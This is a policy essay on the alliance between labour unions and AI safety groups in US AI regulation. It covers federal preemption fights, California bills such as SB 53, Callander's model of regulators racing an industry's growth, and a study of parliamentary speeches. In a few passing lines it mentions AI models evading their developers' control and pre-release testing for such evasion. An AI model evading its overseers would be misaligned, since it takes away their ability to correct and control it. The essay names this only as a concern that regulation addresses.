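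The two movements also disagree about what AI is likely to become. Khan calls artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, "a fantastical technology" and sees no clear evidence yet of mass job losses. Many safety groups exist because they expect such a technology soon. An organiser who thinks the companies are exaggerating will want rules for software already in hospitals, and may regard talk of models escaping control as publicity for those companies.

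Data centres could cause more practical friction between unions and people who want AI development to slow down. Senators and representatives on the left have proposed halting data centre construction, which would appeal to the second group but threaten construction jobs that unions want. The iron workers' support for SB 53 doesn't show whether they would accept a halt, because SB 53 is about safety reports and doesn't stop anyone from building.

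### The fight over federal override

Unions and safety groups have had the most in common in the dispute over preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then sought preemption through an executive order in December. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt at preemption since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

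In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years and required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) lists labour unions among the draft's critics. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group also objected, because it thought the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

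The draft focuses on AI development, a limit that GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) also describes. SB 53 regulates how companies develop and manage their models, while SB 947 and most other human requirements regulate how employers use them. On a plain reading, the draft threatened SB 53, the safety groups' law, much more than the unions' laws, but unions opposed the draft anyway. They may have feared that courts would read "development" broadly, or that Congress would pre-empt workplace laws next. Even so, their opposition helped defend laws that protect few of their members' jobs.

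By late November the industry had lost this fight in the Senate and in Connecticut, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The unions' contribution is hard to judge because many state officials and consumer groups also wanted to keep state laws.

The campaign has also changed how politicians describe the issue. Perriello (2026), in *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta*, compares override to the 1994 trade agreement that many American workers blame for factory closures. That comparison may attract far more voters than a warning about a model evading its developer, but it also frames the dispute as one about jobs.

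### The race to regulate

*Regulating AI* (2025), by the Stanford political economist Steven Callander, gives a reason to think that keeping the power to regulate is valuable even before anyone knows which rules to write. In Callander's account, regulators learn about a technology's harms mainly by watching people use it. But as use grows, so does the industry, which gains the political power to block regulation. Regulators may therefore lose the ability to act before they know which rules are needed.

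An industry's political power depends on how many votes it can deliver, how sympathetic its message is, how much money it has and where its voters live. AI companies have plenty of money. Unions have members in many places and a message people like, which makes them a natural counterweight to AI companies, though Callander doesn't discuss them. Data centres would create jobs and give the AI industry voters in more districts, so construction unions might strengthen the side that other unions oppose.

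As an illustration with invented figures, suppose regulators will understand the harms once the industry reaches a size of 60, but lose the power to act when it reaches 50. They lose the race. Three kinds of policy might change the result:

- A rule that keeps AI out of some jobs halves the industry's growth. Regulators have twice as long, but they also learn half as fast, so they still lose at 50.
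- Unions lobby against the industry, and regulators keep their power until it reaches 65. They now win.
- Developers have to report incidents, so regulators understand the harms at 45. They also win.

Slowing the industry helps only if regulators can learn in some other way, such as through laboratory research. Callander thinks that kind of learning is limited, but it may work better for severe risks, since developers can test whether an AI model tries to evade control before anyone else uses it. In this theoretical model, then, a union's lobbying could help AI safety more than the job rules it lobbies for. The theoretical model doesn't show that unions would use their influence to get the rules the public needs.

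Callander suggests giving an independent agency authority over AI early, or keeping the wealthy parts of the industry separate from the parts that employ many people. Ball fears roughly this kind of agency, because threatened professions could lobby it too. The two fears are compatible, since an agency might face pressure from both the industry and the professions.

### What parliaments say about AI and work

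Parliaments rarely discuss AI and work, which suggests that job protection is not crowding out other concerns about AI. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) searched 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026, using a language model to identify speeches about AI and work and to classify what politicians wanted to do. Such speeches became more common, but were still less than 1 percent of the total in 2026.

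| Proposed response | Share of mentions |
|---|---|
| Help firms and governments adopt AI, or invest in it | 55.2% |
| Regulate or restrict it | 21.8% |
| Train workers | 20.6% |
| Compensate people who lose out | 2.3% |

The radical left most clearly favoured restriction. Greens split evenly between restricting AI and promoting it, and social democrats leaned towards adoption. Radical-right parties also favoured adoption, although earlier research found that workers at risk from automation are more likely to vote for them. Parties in government were more supportive of AI than parties in opposition, so some critics may soften their position once they take office.

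These figures make it unlikely that job protection has taken over parliamentary debate about AI. But a union can win a clause in a bill without anyone making a speech about it. The study covers only AI and work, so it can't show whether time spent on jobs reduced the time spent on weapons or loss of control. The tiny share for compensation is discouraging for anyone who hopes to pay workers for lost jobs and judge safety separately.

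### Two readings of the alliance

On the favourable reading, unions give a small safety movement the support of their many members, and together they keep governments able to act. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). A broad federal override could have stopped such regulations from taking effect.

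On the unfavourable reading, unions protect jobs with influence that somebody could have used to reduce severe risks. California's labour leaders used their influence over Newsom's presidential hopes to win bills on issues such as dismissal and surveillance. A governor who signs seven such bills may feel that they satisfy the demand for AI regulation.

There is little sign so far that laws protecting jobs crowd out laws on the most severe AI risks. On the day he signed the labour bills, Newsom also signed a law requiring gene synthesis companies to check their customers and the genetic material they send out (Governor of California). He has also signed SB 813, which sets up independent assessments of AI risks. Sen. Jerry McNerney wrote that bill, along with SB 947 and SB 1011 (Sen. Jerry McNerney's office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*).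 Nobody can observe whether the audits dropped from SB 53 would have survived if labour leaders had made them a condition of their support.

The other worry is that someone who hears a union call driverless taxis unsafe, and later sees Waymo's crash figures, might take the next warning about AI less seriously. Warnings from AI companies' staff should be harder to dismiss, since their employers would probably earn more by releasing the models.

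The best test of the alliance between unions and safety groups would be a bill in Congress that overrode state laws on AI development but explicitly protected every state law on AI at work. If unions still opposed the bill, that would be strong evidence that they support safety rules even when job protections are not at stake. If they dropped their opposition, safety groups would learn that they could not rely on unions to defend those rules. A bill that required strict federal audits but overrode state laws on AI at work would similarly test whether safety groups would stand by the unions.

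Lobbying records could show how unions divide their effort. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and found that businesses cited less evidence than other groups in comments of the same length. A similar study could count how often unions and professional associations ask for anything on weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Comparing states would be less informative, because states that favour job rules tend to favour other AI rules too.

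A survey experiment could measure distrust directly. Researchers would show half the participants a news story in which a union's safety claim turns out to be weak, and the other half an unrelated story. Everyone would then read the same warning about a model evading its developer's control. If 60 percent of those who read the unrelated story believed the warning, researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a drop to 55 percent in the other group.
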